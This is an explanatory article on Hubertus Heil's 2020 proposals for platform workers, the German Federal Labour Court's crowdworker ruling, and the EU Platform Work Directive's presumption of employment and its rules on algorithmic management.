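# Hubertus Heil on platform work, algorithmic management and the EU Platform Work Directive

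## Platform work and the question of who is an employee

Hubertus Heil, a Social Democrat (SPD), was Germany's labour minister from 2018 to 2025. In November 2020 his ministry published key points for a national law on fair platform work. He later called for EU rules, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024. On 14 November 2026 he announced that he would stand for the SPD chair at the party's conference in Bremen in January, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Heil tritt an*. Four days later he was still standing, against the party leadership's wishes, the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported in *Heil bereit zu Kampfkandidatur um SPD-Vorsitz* (2026).

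Platform work is paid work that a company organises through an app or website. Some of it is local, such as driving a passenger, delivering a meal or cleaning a flat. The rest is done online, from anywhere, and ranges from tiny tasks worth a few cents or euros to well-paid engineering, writing and design. German lawyers often call people who take on such jobs, especially the small ones, "crowdworkers". The two types overlap, since a worker may receive a task and report on it entirely through an app but have to drive somewhere to do it.

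Most platforms treat these workers as solo self-employed, meaning self-employed with no employees of their own, and present themselves as mere go-betweens. A representative of Helpling, a platform for cleaners, once compared his company to a supermarket notice board. Johanna Wenckebach, a labour lawyer, recounted this in *Systemrelevant 35* (2020), a podcast from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the trade unions, and disagreed with the comparison. Unlike people who pin cards to a notice board, cleaners on a platform depend on customers' ratings for their next job, and Wenckebach described some who put up with insults and discrimination because they feared a bad rating.

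### What depends on the answer

In Germany, paid leave, sick pay, protection against dismissal and representation by a works council (a body elected by the firm's staff) largely depend on being an employee, as does most social insurance. A self-employed courier who breaks a leg has no employer who must keep paying him. The platform can also close his account, and he cannot challenge this under the law on unfair dismissal.

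Companies therefore save money when they can call a worker self-employed, and some do so even when the facts of the work make that person an employee, a practice known as bogus self-employment. This harms the worker, but Wenckebach pointed out that it also deprives the social insurance funds of contributions, and that during the pandemic the state had to support people for whom no platform had paid in.

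Nobody knew in 2020 how many people in Germany did platform work. Wenckebach gave a range of 500,000 to 1.6 million and said these were estimates. A week earlier, experts had told the labour committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the group was not very large and that little was known about its working conditions.

Any such estimate depends on whom researchers ask and whom they count. People who fill in web surveys for small rewards are probably more likely than other people to do small paid jobs online, so an online survey may well give a higher figure than a telephone survey. Wenckebach mentioned students who do small tasks for a few hours at the weekend, partly for fun. They belong in a count of everyone who has ever earned money through a platform, but not in a count of people who live from it.

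For a labour minister, the number of people who earn their living through platforms matters more than the number who have tried one, and a single total does not separate the two. The same caution applies to the best-known EU figure, the European Commission's 2021 estimate that more than 28 million people worked through platforms. The Commission forecast that this number would reach 43 million by 2025.

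### The legal test

Section 611a of the German Civil Code, in force since April 2017, defines an employee. Before then, judges had developed the test case by case. An employee is someone who has agreed by contract to work in the service of another person, under instruction, directed by others and in personal dependence. Instructions may cover the content of the work and how, when and where the worker does it. A person works under instruction if he is not essentially free to organise his work and choose his hours. Courts must weigh all the circumstances together, and if the way people actually work points to employment, the label on the contract does not matter.

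Instruction and direction by others are overlapping concepts. In *Arbeitnehmerstatus eines Crowdworkers* (2020), the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, treats instruction as the narrower concept and the core of the test for employee status. Direction by others is a wider concept that applies above all when a company fits the worker into its own organisation, and it also covers unusual arrangements in which nobody gives orders in the ordinary sense.

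Clients also give instructions to self-employed people. A householder may tell a painter what colour the wall should be and that it must be dry by Friday. These instructions concern the result and do not make the painter an employee. An employer's instructions also cover how the work is done and how the worker behaves while doing it. The kind of work matters too, because a simple job leaves the worker little to decide, and a few rules can remove even that freedom.

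To be an employee, a worker must be *personally* dependent under the law, not just economically dependent. Someone who has worked for a single client for years and would be in trouble without that client may still be self-employed. Much of the argument about platforms is about how an app could make a worker personally dependent.

### An app in the manager's place

Judges developed this test for workplaces where a person gives the orders. On a platform, software does much of that. Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work: assigning tasks, setting pay, and monitoring, rating and suspending workers. Instead of ordering a worker to do a job, the software can offer it, and the worker can ignore the offer. In case 9 AZR 102/20, decided on 1 December 2020, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered whether such a person works under instruction.

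The man who brought the case worked for a company that checked how shops and petrol stations displayed branded products. The company split its clients' orders into small jobs and offered them to registered users through an app. A job might involve photographing a shelf and asking the staff questions. He sometimes announced himself, carrying a letter on the client's letterhead, and sometimes posed as a customer. From February 2017 he spent about 20 hours a week on this and earned an average of 1,749.34 euros a month. In one eleven-month period he completed 2,978 jobs, or about nine a day.

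On paper, the worker was free to decline any job, and the company did not have to offer him one. The framework agreement allowed him to use his own staff or subcontractors. The app's terms of use stated that no employment relationship existed and that he was under nobody's instructions.

The app located his phone by GPS and showed him open jobs up to 50 kilometres away, though he could choose a smaller radius. An offer usually stayed open for two to four weeks, and the fee rose the longer nobody took it. Once he accepted a job, he normally had two hours to complete it, and the job description set out each step. If he missed the deadline, he earned nothing and the job went back on the platform. He could also cancel a job he had accepted, and according to the company he did so 17 times without penalty.

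He received experience points on top of his fee for completed work. Points raised his level, and a higher level let him hold more jobs at once. At level 15, the last he reached, he could hold fifteen jobs and do them in any order.

Higher levels were worth money because they let a user hold more jobs at once. A user with fifteen jobs could plan a route past several petrol stations instead of making a whole trip for one fee. The advisory firm PKF Fasselt notes in *Classification under employment law of crowdworkers in the case of control methods* that combining several jobs on one route in effect raised the hourly wage. Heuking (2021), a law firm, adds that higher levels could also open up better-paid jobs, and that the app displayed how many points the user still needed.

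In April 2018 the managing director wrote to the man that, to avoid further disagreements, the company would offer him no more jobs and would delete his account. The man belonged to the metalworkers' union IG Metall and sued with its support. He lost before the Munich labour court in February 2019 and again before the regional labour court that December. The regional judges reasoned that he had been free to decide whether to take jobs and how many, and that neither incentives nor the threat of sanctions had influenced him.

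The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) agreed with the regional judges that the framework agreement was not an employment contract, because it obliged nobody to do anything. But the regional judges had looked only at the moment before the worker accepted a job, and the court thought they should also have considered what came after, when he had almost nothing left to decide.

The court then weighed the facts itself. It first found that his right to use subcontractors was worthless, because every job ran through a personal account that he could not transfer, and the terms treated sharing it as "abuse or fraud". He therefore had to do the work in person. The work was also simple, and the app prescribed it step by step. The company objected that it had merely described the result its clients wanted, but the judges disagreed. They found that being able to choose whether to take the photographs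 or ask the questions first gave him minimal freedom at best.

The company's best argument was that workers remained free to refuse jobs. The court answered that a company can steer people without giving them orders. If it arranges the work so that they keep accepting jobs and carry them out personally, to precise specifications and within a set time, it can plan as securely as if it had its own staff. A platform's incentive system can create personal dependence in this way. In this case, the judges found that the checks were worthwhile only for people who accepted jobs regularly over a long period.

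Ratings and location tracking mattered less in the case than early comment suggested. Wenckebach, speaking the day after the ruling with only a press release available, listed both alongside the levels. The published facts include no star ratings from customers; the closest equivalent was the points and levels. The app did use GPS to find nearby jobs, and the company threatened to block anyone who falsified their location. The man argued that tracking had also pushed him to accept jobs regularly, but the court relied mainly on how the company had designed the jobs and the levels.

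I think the step from incentives to dependence is the weakest part of the reasoning.

 

The man kept his level however long he paused, so a month off would have cost him only that month's fees. A freelance translator with one large client also feels pressure to accept work, and by the court's own account that kind of pressure does not make her an employee. The difference must be that the company built the incentive to accept jobs into the app and then dictated the work in detail. Both elements seem necessary, so a platform with levels but real freedom in how people do the job would be a much harder case.

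He won only in part. The court found that he had still been an employee in June 2019, so the email of April 2018 had not ended the relationship. But the company had sent a second, precautionary notice of dismissal during the appeal, which was valid. His employment therefore ended on 31 July 2019, well over a year before the ruling. The court sent his claim for 4,723.22 euros in unpaid wages back to the regional court.

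Other courts are guided by the Federal Labour Court, but they must still assess the facts of each case. Wenckebach expected platforms to adjust their terms and drop a feature or two so that their workers would count as self-employed again. She also thought no single judgment could solve the problem of proof. A worker who claims to be an employee has to prove the facts, but he sees only what the app shows him, while the platform knows how its software assigns jobs. Heil's ministry had included a change to the burden of proof in the key points it published just days before the ruling.

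## Heil's key points of November 2020

Heil's ministry (BMAS) took up platform work through food delivery, publishing a joint paper with the food workers' union NGG in February 2019 on couriers who deliver meals ordered through apps. *Arbeitsbedingungen von Essenslieferantinnen und -lieferanten in der Plattformökonomie* (2019) reports that riders had to buy and repair their own bicycles, and some also paid for their phones and outdoor clothing. Employed riders generally had fixed-term contracts, which weakened works councils because members lost their seats when their contracts ran out. The other riders were solo self-employed, although the company's app directed their working day.

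The ministry and the union thought collective agreements were the best remedy. Until platforms signed some, the ministry and the union encouraged riders to ask the state pension insurer to rule on their status. Either side can request such a ruling, and the insurer can demand unpaid contributions retroactively. But each rider had to do this alone, against the company that assigned the work. The ministry promised to look for a more general solution and gave the task to its new think tank, the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft.

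The think tank had opened in October 2018 with twelve staff. According to *Soziale Innovationen als Paradigma*, an insider account by Zirden, Schönstein and colleagues, it tried out new ways of working but remained a subdivision of the ministry and sent its proposals up through the usual channels. It held workshops with outside experts, whose advice is recorded in a reader from the BMAS. The experts suggested bringing the self-employed into the state pension scheme, with help for low earners, and making ratings more transparent. They also warned that EU competition law set limits on minimum fees and collective bargaining. Most of this advice reappeared in the key points, which the think tank drew up after talks with all sides, according to Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft's *A look back at 2020 for the Policy Lab* (2020).

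The sources disagree about when Heil's key points were published. Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft's *Better conditions for platform and remote work* gives 2 December 2020, a day after Heil presented them at the government's Digital Summit. But content.de, a platform for commissioned texts, had already commented on them in a press release of 30 November, so they were out by then. According to the record of the summit session, *Gute Arbeit in der Plattformökonomie*, Heil debated them with, among others, Arne-Christian Sigge of content.de's board and Irina Kretschmer, who writes for the platform. The Federal Labour Court decided the crowdworker case on the same day, 1 December.

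### What Heil proposed

The ministry wanted to regulate platforms that steer the relationship between customer and worker and influence both the contract and how people carry it out. Basic Thinking (2020), a German technology blog, quoted this definition and noted that it excluded platforms that only put customers and workers in touch.

The ministry conceded that many solo self-employed platform workers receive no direct instructions and so are not employees. It argued that the platforms nevertheless direct them much as an employer would, often through software. It wanted these workers to stay self-employed but receive part of an employee's protection. It also wanted to make it easier for workers whom a platform had wrongly labelled self-employed to prove that they were employees.

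Pension insurance was probably the most expensive item. DIA's *Was wird aus der Rente bei Click- und Gigwork?* (2023) explains that a German state pension depends on what a person has paid in. Most self-employed people do not have to pay in, so someone who spends ten years as a self-employed courier can end up with a ten-year gap. According to *Germany* (2020), a summary by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace insurance, the ministry proposed to bring platform workers into the scheme and make platforms share the contributions. The change would have meant less to people who deliver meals at weekends alongside a regular full-time job, because they already earn a pension in that job. On health insurance, the ministry promised only to examine what was possible, according to Basic Thinking.

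Heil also wanted better accident insurance, above all for couriers. According to the 2019 paper with NGG, accident insurance was already compulsory for every rider, employed or not. Wenckebach therefore overstated the gap when saying in the podcast that delivery workers had been completely unprotected against accidents during the pandemic. Employers paid the contributions for their employees, while self-employed riders paid their own and could opt out if they worked fewer than 15 hours a week or only briefly during the year. A self-employed student who rode for twelve hours a week could save the contribution but would then have no cover after a crash.

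Basic Thinking also lists sick pay, maternity protection and leave among the proposals and says that platforms were to make up the earnings of workers who fell ill. EUROGIP omits all three from its six-point summary, so it is less clear how committed the ministry was to them than to pensions. They would also have been hard to design, because a courier who works for three apps and chooses new hours every week has no regular wage on which to base payments. The rules would have had to specify which platform pays and how to average the courier's earnings.

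The ministry proposed minimum notice periods that would increase with the time a person had worked through the platform. Without them, a platform could end the relationship with an email, as the company in the crowdworker case had tried to do. A notice period would have given people who depended on the work for their living some weeks to find another income, though it would not have stopped the platform from closing their accounts.

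Platforms also write the contract terms, which workers can only accept or decline. Heil wanted to limit this. Sigge did not object to fair terms, but in *content.de nimmt Stellung zum Eckpunktepapier des BMAS* (2020) he defended standard ones, because a platform with thousands of authors cannot negotiate with each of them. He added that large employers also use uniform contracts. This is true, but those contracts are often based on a union agreement, which platform authors do not have.

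Heil also committed to letting workers take their ratings to another platform. Without this, a cleaner with three years of good reviews loses them when she changes apps, which gives her a reason to put up with worse conditions where she is. But a score from one platform may mean little on another that rates different work or uses a different scale. A certificate of completed work would be easier to transfer, and content.de already issued one to its authors every year.

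Finally, the ministry wanted platforms to be more open about how they operate. Wenckebach pointed out that many workers do not know what goes into their rating, and she also wanted them to be able to contest it. IG Metall had already helped set up a voluntary ombuds office for disputes between crowdworkers and platforms, but only some platforms took part.

### Who has to prove what

In a German civil case, each side normally has to prove the facts that help it, and loses the point if those facts remain unclear. When workers say they are employees, the best evidence is often in the platform's software.

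Suppose a courier believes the app sends fewer orders to people who turn jobs down. This would matter in court, because the freedom to refuse jobs is worth less if refusing them lowers her earnings. She can show that she refused two orders on Monday and received hardly any on Tuesday. The platform can answer that few customers ordered on Tuesday. Only the platform has the records that would settle the question, and it has little reason to produce them as long as she bears the burden of proof.

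If the platform bore the burden of proof, the same uncertainty would count against the company, which would have to disclose its records or lose on that point. The Civil Code's definition of an employee would not change. A platform whose designers really set their own prices and hours could still win by proving this, and it would have the documents to do so.

Heil's ministry proposed reversing the burden of proof but did not work it out as a rule. The trade union federation DGB did so in March 2021. Its *Regeln für Plattformarbeit* calls for a presumption of employment based on a list of signs that workers can see when they use the app. These include prices set by the platform, its control over who gets which job, ratings used to discipline workers, close monitoring, and detailed rules on how, when and where to do the work. If a worker pointed to such signs, the platform would have to prove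 genuine self-employment. The list matters because without one, anybody with an account could claim to be an employee. Workers would be no better off, though, if the signs on it could only be proved with evidence from inside the software.

Sigge instead wanted the authorities to certify a platform's business model once, which would avoid thousands of individual disputes. That would give platforms certainty and might suit a marketplace that treats all its authors alike. But it fits badly with a legal test based on how people actually work, and a platform can change its app soon after it is certified.

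### Bargaining without forming a cartel

Employees who agree to demand 15 euros an hour are bargaining collectively, but self-employed couriers who do the same may count as businesses fixing a price under competition law. EU law forbids cartels and generally treats a self-employed person as an undertaking, however small. Wenckebach, who favoured collective bargaining for such workers, admitted that the comparison with a cartel was not far-fetched.

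Couriers should be treated differently from sellers in a cartel because they have less power. A cartel deprives customers of the benefits of competition between strong sellers, whereas couriers face a single company that writes the terms and sets the fee. The DGB argued that couriers have hardly any bargaining power and that an agreement among them is unlike one among firms.

German law already had a partial exception. Section 12a of the Collective Agreements Act allows unions to conclude agreements for self-employed people who depend economically on one client, which as a rule means that they earn more than half their pay there. Many platform workers use several apps and miss this threshold. A courier who earns 40% of her income from one platform, 35% from another and the remaining 25% from a third does not legally depend on any of them. The DGB wanted to lower the threshold to one third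 of income, which would have covered her work for the first two platforms. It also wanted solo self-employed people below that threshold to be explicitly exempt from the ban on cartels.

Heil's ministry wanted to let the solo self-employed organise and negotiate jointly, but it was uncertain whether a German law could achieve this. Wenckebach thought that the freedom of collective bargaining in the German constitution took precedence over competition rules and that parliament only needed to make this clear. She acknowledged, though, that the European Court of Justice had not settled the question, and the DGB described the EU rules as an obstacle. A platform could have challenged a German exemption in court under EU law.

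The European Commission removed much of this risk in September 2022, when it issued guidelines on collective agreements for the solo self-employed. It stated that agreements on working conditions between digital labour platforms and the solo self-employed people who work through them fall outside the EU ban on cartels. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law and do not bind the Court of Justice. They also do not require platforms to negotiate, so couriers still need enough members, or enough public pressure, to make a company do so.

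### The objections

Basic Thinking argued that the ministry had ignored workers' freedom to choose. It said platform workers know the conditions and decide whether to take each job, whereas employees must do what their employer assigns. The ministry itself had conceded that platform workers receive no direct instructions, so the blog considered the comparison with employees contrived.

The crowdworker judgment, issued two days before the blog post, had already weakened this argument. The court found that incentives can leave workers little real freedom to refuse work, even if they are formally free to do so. It is also doubtful that workers know the conditions if they cannot see how the platform rates them and distributes jobs. Wenckebach added that many cleaners and drivers are migrants in a weak position on the labour market, and that the law treats them as if they could negotiate. The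 objection holds for people who do a few small tasks for fun and would rather keep the whole fee. The key points would have brought them into the pension scheme too, unless a later bill had exempted small earnings.

The blog also suspected that the ministry mainly wanted more people to pay into social insurance, even though many had deliberately chosen work without contributions. New contributors do help the pension fund in the short run, but they also acquire pension rights. Leaving them out costs everyone else money, because the state supports people who reach old age without enough to live on. The ministry proposed charging platforms as well, which suggests that it was not simply looking for more contributors.

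Content.de thought the paper went broadly in the right direction, but its main concern was also money. The platform already paid a levy on every order to the Künstlersozialkasse, a social insurance fund for artists and writers that their clients help to finance. It feared that sites which only arrange contacts, such as Facebook, would pay nothing and undercut it, although they offer authors less protection. This was a real weakness in the ministry's definition, because a platform could have escaped the charges by giving workers more freedom, which would be welcome, but also by dropping services that protect them, such as secure payment and dispute settlement. Sigge also complained that the ministry had thought mainly of deliveries and household services and too little of creative work, where no platform dominates the market.

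Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry, doubted that lawmakers could define platform work at all. Bitkom (2020) raised this doubt a week before the key points appeared, when it opposed two motions by the Left party on the same subject. By April 2021 it was more accommodating, at least towards the EU. In *Preserving platform based job creation and innovation in the EU* (2021), Bitkom accepted that basic rules could require platforms to disclose their terms and explain the effects of algorithmic management, and asked for legal certainty about who is self-employed.

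Wenckebach disagreed with some commentators' view that the judgment had made a new law unnecessary, replying that it decided only one case and that the next claimant would have to prove the facts again. The judgment also did not help people who really are self-employed, for whom the proposals on pensions, notice and bargaining were meant.

### Further demands from the unions

The DGB welcomed the key points as a first step but wanted considerably more. It asked for works councils to represent self-employed people who depend on a platform, and for the legal concept of a workplace to include those that exist only in an app. It wanted unions to have the right to contact workers through the platform's own channels without the company reading the messages. It also wanted unions to be able to sue over certain breaches themselves, because couriers who fear losing their accounts rarely go to court.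 Platforms that blocked someone would have to give reasons and hear an appeal.

To show how urgent this was, the federation cited research that found almost 6% of working people in Germany earned between a quarter and half of their income through platforms. The ministry's 2019 paper with NGG cites a study in which up to 5% of adults were active on platforms and 70% of those earned money there, often on the side, so at most 3.5% of adults had any platform income. The two studies counted different populations, but the DGB's number looks high for people who get that much of their income from platforms.

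### What became of the proposals

Heil's key points were a statement of intent that needed a draft bill, cabinet approval and a majority in parliament to become law, and he had ten months left before the election of September 2021. His party governed with the conservative CDU/CSU, whose speaker Thomas Heilmann was still asking for basic figures on platform work at a hearing a week before the paper came out (Deutscher Bundestag, *Protokoll der 100. Sitzung*, 2020). In January 2021 the labour committee recommended rejecting the Left's two motions (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). In March the Greens submitted a motion calling for a bill to clarify the status of platform workers and protect the self-employed among them (Deutscher Bundestag). An article in Social Europe urged the ministry to turn its key points into a draft law as soon as possible. No such law followed before the election.

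Lack of time and the prospect of EU action were probably two reasons why the key points did not become law. The ministry had referred in them to the Commission's plans for digital services, and Wenckebach agreed that a single country can do little about companies that operate worldwide. Once EU rules on platform work were expected, a German law might have needed rewriting within a few years.

The proposals that would have cost platforms the most were not revived, and self-employed platform workers have gained no general right to sick pay, leave or a notice period from them. The pension plan also stalled, and in February 2023 the DIA was still discussing options such as collecting contributions when the platform pays out the fee.

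Other ideas came back through EU law. According to a 2026 presentation from the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, a labour law institute, the directive contains rules on transparency, complaints and data portability. The directive also addresses the burden of proof through a presumption of employment. In a 2026 answer published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government confirmed that Germany still had to write this presumption into national law.

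## The EU rules Heil asked for and what the directive requires

Germany held the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2020, so Heil chaired the EU's labour ministers while his staff were drafting the key points. On the first day of the presidency, his ministry announced that the ministers would discuss working conditions in the platform economy and a European framework for AI, according to BMAS's *Launch of Germany’s Council Presidency* (2020). In his foreword to BMAS's *Deutschlands Vorsitz im Rat der Europäischen Union* (2020), Heil wrote that platforms had great potential but needed better regulation and clearer responsibility, and that "we must not confuse digitalisation with exploitation". He promised to help the Commission find solutions but did not yet propose any.

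The ministers met by video on 3 December 2020. Heil told them that platform work would only grow, and they broadly agreed that opaque algorithmic management made it hard for workers to claim their rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Video conference of employment and social policy ministers, 3 December 2020* (2020). The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *EU ministers are rather against creation of a new worker status* that France, Italy and Luxembourg wanted binding EU rules, while the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland wanted to apply existing law properly first. Nicolas Schmit, then the EU's commissioner for jobs, preferred to extend workers' rights without starting from the question of who is an employee, because he feared an endless debate. Heil "went in the same direction", the agency wrote, although his own key points from a few days earlier included a change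 to the burden of proof.

In January 2021, Heil wrote to the SPD's members of parliament that it was time to act and that the EU had now taken up the issue (Heil, 2021). By the end of that year, he was backing a specific rule on employment status.

### The open letter

On 29 November 2021 Heil signed the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Open letter to the President of the European Commission* (2021), addressed to Ursula von der Leyen. The labour ministers of Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Italy also signed, as did two ETUC leaders and 13 members of the European Parliament. Most of the 13 were Social Democrats, Greens or from the Left, but Dennis Radtke of Germany's conservative CDU signed too.

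They asked for:

- a presumption of employment, with the burden of proof on the platform
- disclosure of how software sets prices and assigns work, and which factors count
- a say for workers and their unions in how the software functions
- a ban on dismissal by algorithm
- workers' control over their own personal data
- registration of platforms with a public authority, and publication of key data about them

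They rejected a third legal status between employee and self-employed. They also added, as a "note of caution", that a platform working with genuinely self-employed people could prove it and carry on as before.

### How the presumption lost its list

The Commission published its proposal ten days later. The DGB explained in its comments on the draft that courts and authorities would presume employment if a platform met at least two of five criteria. One criterion was that the platform set or capped pay, and another was that it imposed binding rules on appearance, conduct towards customers or the way of working. The other three concerned supervision, limits on a worker's freedom to organise the work, and limits on working for anyone else.

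In October 2022 the ETUC and four other organisations warned in a joint letter that companies could write contracts that avoided four of the five criteria on paper and continue as before (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU*, 2022). Parliament's employment committee agreed and dropped the threshold that December.

The Council moved the other way. It agreed its position in June 2023, according to the timeline in WageIndicator's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2024), and required three criteria out of seven to trigger the presumption. It had reached seven by splitting the criterion on freedom to organise work into three: choosing hours, refusing tasks and sending a substitute. A platform that restricted all three would have met the new threshold on those grounds alone. But an app that set the fee and tracked each delivery by GPS, while leaving couriers free to refuse orders and choose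 their hours, would have met the Commission's threshold with those two facts and fallen short of the Council's. Many delivery apps describe themselves in roughly these terms.

The member states could not agree on any list, so the negotiators left it out. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) instead presumes employment where there are "facts indicating direction and control" under national law, collective agreements or practice, taking account of European Court of Justice case law. The platform must then prove that the worker is not an employee. Article 4, like German law, puts how people actually work above the label in the contract, and it expressly includes how software organises that work.

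This is close to what campaigners feared in 2021. According to Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project*, the Financial Times reported shortly before the open letter on a draft that left the criteria to member states, and mentioned concerns about uncertainty for platforms and workers.

The adopted rule also looks circular. A worker triggers the presumption by showing signs of direction and control, which are much of what makes someone an employee. If a national court demanded full proof of them at the start, the presumption would be worthless. Article 5 is meant to prevent this by requiring an "effective" presumption that makes the procedure easier for workers and does not add to what they must show. So "indicating" direction and control has to require much less than proving them. Each country decides how much less, and a parliament that wants to help workers can still write its own list of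 signs.

The presumption also does not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a member state extends it to them. This is a large gap for Germany, because the pension insurer's rulings on status concern social security. A courier could win in the labour court while the insurer continued to apply the ordinary test. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

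The open letter's signatories had worried that workers would have to start proceedings themselves. The directive partly addresses this by letting workers' representatives start a case where national law allows it, and by requiring an authority that suspects a wrong classification to take action itself. The courts' power to order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential records, matters at least as much as the formal burden of proof.

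The industry association Bitkom (2021) welcomed a common European approach because it would prevent a patchwork of conflicting national rules, but warned against treating all platform jobs alike. The directive deals with that second concern by allowing platforms to rebut the presumption of employment when it is wrong. Bitkom's concern about the patchwork was stronger, and the final text made the problem worse because the same app may face a different test in every member state. The unions still gained something from this, since platforms cannot design their apps to stay below a threshold that isn't fixed.

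### What platforms may not collect and must disclose

Article 7 bans a platform's automated systems from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or on private conversations, including those with union representatives. The systems may not predict whether someone will join a union or go on strike, or infer health, religion, migration status or sexual orientation. Platforms also may not collect data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, so an app may not track a courier's journey home after she logs off. The article still allows one form of biometric check, in which a platform compares a selfie with a photograph the courier supplied earlier, if data protection law permits it. The platform may not search for her face in a database of many people.

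The directive's introduction rules out consent as a way around this, because people who depend on a platform for work can rarely refuse it freely.

The letter's signatories got most of what they wanted on disclosure. Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers which decisions its software takes or supports, including those on pay and access to jobs. It must name the main factors and their relative importance, and explain how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. If refusing orders is one of the main factors, the platform must say so to workers like the courier who suspected that her refusals on Monday had led to fewer orders on Tuesday. It must do this by their first working day at the latest, and again before any change that affects their working conditions. The platform does not have to publish its code, and the courier could not learn from a general list of factors how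 the software treated her on a given day.

Article 9 also gives workers the right to take their ratings and reviews with them, free of charge, and to have the platform send them directly to a competitor. Heil's key points had included the same idea. But the competitor does not have to give the ratings any weight.

Article 10 addresses the demand that an algorithm must never fire anyone. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Software may still recommend the decision, so an employee could approve fifty recommendations an hour without properly reviewing them. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to have enough staff with the training and authority to override the system, and by protecting those staff from dismissal for doing so. Platforms must also work with workers' representatives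 at least every two years to evaluate how automated decisions affect people.

Platforms can harm workers without announcing a decision. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) describes freelancers who stay on marketplaces for months while invitations from clients dwindle, and asks whether workers and regulators will see such harm clearly enough to challenge it. The directive treats limits on access to jobs as a restriction of the account, but a freelancer who has dropped from the first page of search results to the fourth may just think that business is slow.

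The directive gives workers and unions less say than the letter's wording suggested. Article 13 requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country, but they cannot veto the system. German works councils already have more power, since an employer needs their agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff, but a platform can have a works council only if its workers are employees.

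The directive does not create a general register of platforms either. Platforms must declare the work of their employees to the authorities (Article 16) and report how many people work through them, with what status and on what terms (Article 17). They must update this information every six months, or once a year if they are small and the member state permits it. On request, they must add average hours and income. The data go to authorities and workers' representatives, not the public, but could help separate regular from occasional platform workers in Germany's figures.

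### Which rules protect the self-employed

The directive rests on two parts of the EU treaties. One lets the EU set working conditions for employees, and the other lets it protect everyone's personal data. The directive's rules on how software handles personal data therefore apply to the self-employed, while those on safety and consultation do not.

| Rule | Does it protect self-employed platform workers? |
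|---|---|
| Presumption of employment (Articles 4 and 5) | They can use it to challenge their status |
| Banned data (7) | Yes |
| Disclosure and portable ratings (9) | Yes |
| Human decision on suspension (10) | Yes |
| Explanation and review (11) | Yes, unless they are "business users" |
| Health and safety (12) | No |
| Consultation on new software (13) | No |

The exception for business users could be large. The term comes from a 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through online platforms, and it includes individuals who offer services to consumers in a professional capacity. A self-employed cleaner who finds private households through a marketplace may well be a business user. A courier's status is less clear, because she may be providing her service to the delivery company rather than to the customer. The 2019 regulation's complaint rules apply to business users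 instead.

### A courier loses her account

Suppose a delivery company's software recommends suspending a courier because her trips have taken longer than the app predicted. A member of staff must make the decision. The company must give her its reasons in writing by the time the suspension takes effect, and she can ask for an explanation in plain language from a contact person who knows the case. She may be able to resolve the problem with that person by showing that one restaurant kept her waiting for forty minutes.

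If that fails, she can request a review, and the company must send a specific written answer within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the company must reverse it within two weeks of making the decision, or compensate her if it cannot. But the two weeks for its answer start only when she requests the review, so if she waits a few days before complaining, the deadline for reversing the suspension may pass before she has an answer. The directive does not lift the suspension in the meantime, so she could lose two weeks' income even if she wins.

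She can then go to court, where a union can act for her or support her, and the company may not punish her for it. The directive gives her a right to reasons and a review, but no general right to keep her account. The company can leave a harsh but lawful suspension in place if it explains it properly. Her status matters because an employee can also rely on unfair dismissal law. In Germany she normally has only three weeks after written notice to sue, so she should not wait for the review. If she is self-employed, she will probably want to invoke the presumption of employment as well. If she counts as a business user, she loses the directive's explanation and two-week reply but keeps the right to a human decision.

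The directive binds member states, so a courier cannot normally enforce these rules against a private company until her country has transposed them into national law. Two days before the deadline of 2 December 2026, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) urged governments to do so. Authorities can impose fines for breaches of Articles 7 to 11 where data protection is at stake, up to the maximum under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

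### Should every workplace have these rules?

The directive does not protect a warehouse worker whose shifts and targets are set by software, although that worker faces most of the same problems as a courier. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that an EU survey in October 2026 found that 42% of the small and medium-sized companies it covered already used AI or algorithmic management. The two labour lawyers argue that existing law leaves gaps. An employer can comply fully with the GDPR, which protects personal data, and still set targets that nobody can meet. The EU's AI Act treats some systems used in employment as high-risk, but it does not cover software that falls outside its definition of AI, as a simple scheduling program might.

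In November 2025 the European Parliament's employment committee called for a legislative proposal on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Before the plenary vote, Bitkom (2025) asked MEPs to reject the committee's report. The association had been more accommodating about platforms in 2021, and its resistance grew once such rules might apply to its own members as ordinary employers.

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament adopted a weakened version of its report *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The centre-right European People's Party had the word "legislative" removed, so that Parliament asked only for a "proposal", Agence Europe reported. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the news service MLex, thought this ambiguity unlikely to end a deadlock inside the Commission. The ETUC nevertheless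 took the vote as a clear signal and called for binding rules in the planned Quality Jobs Act, according to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions.

The Commission replied on 10 March 2026. It repeated its general commitment to answer such resolutions with a legislative act, but made this depend on talks with unions and employers, and a source in Parliament called the reply "real doublespeak", Agence Europe reported. The reply also contains the most serious argument against a new law, which is that the GDPR and the AI Act already regulate much of this area. The Commission wanted to enforce and clarify them first, and add only targeted measures where they fall short. A third set of rules would mean more paperwork for companies that already have to document the same software under both laws.

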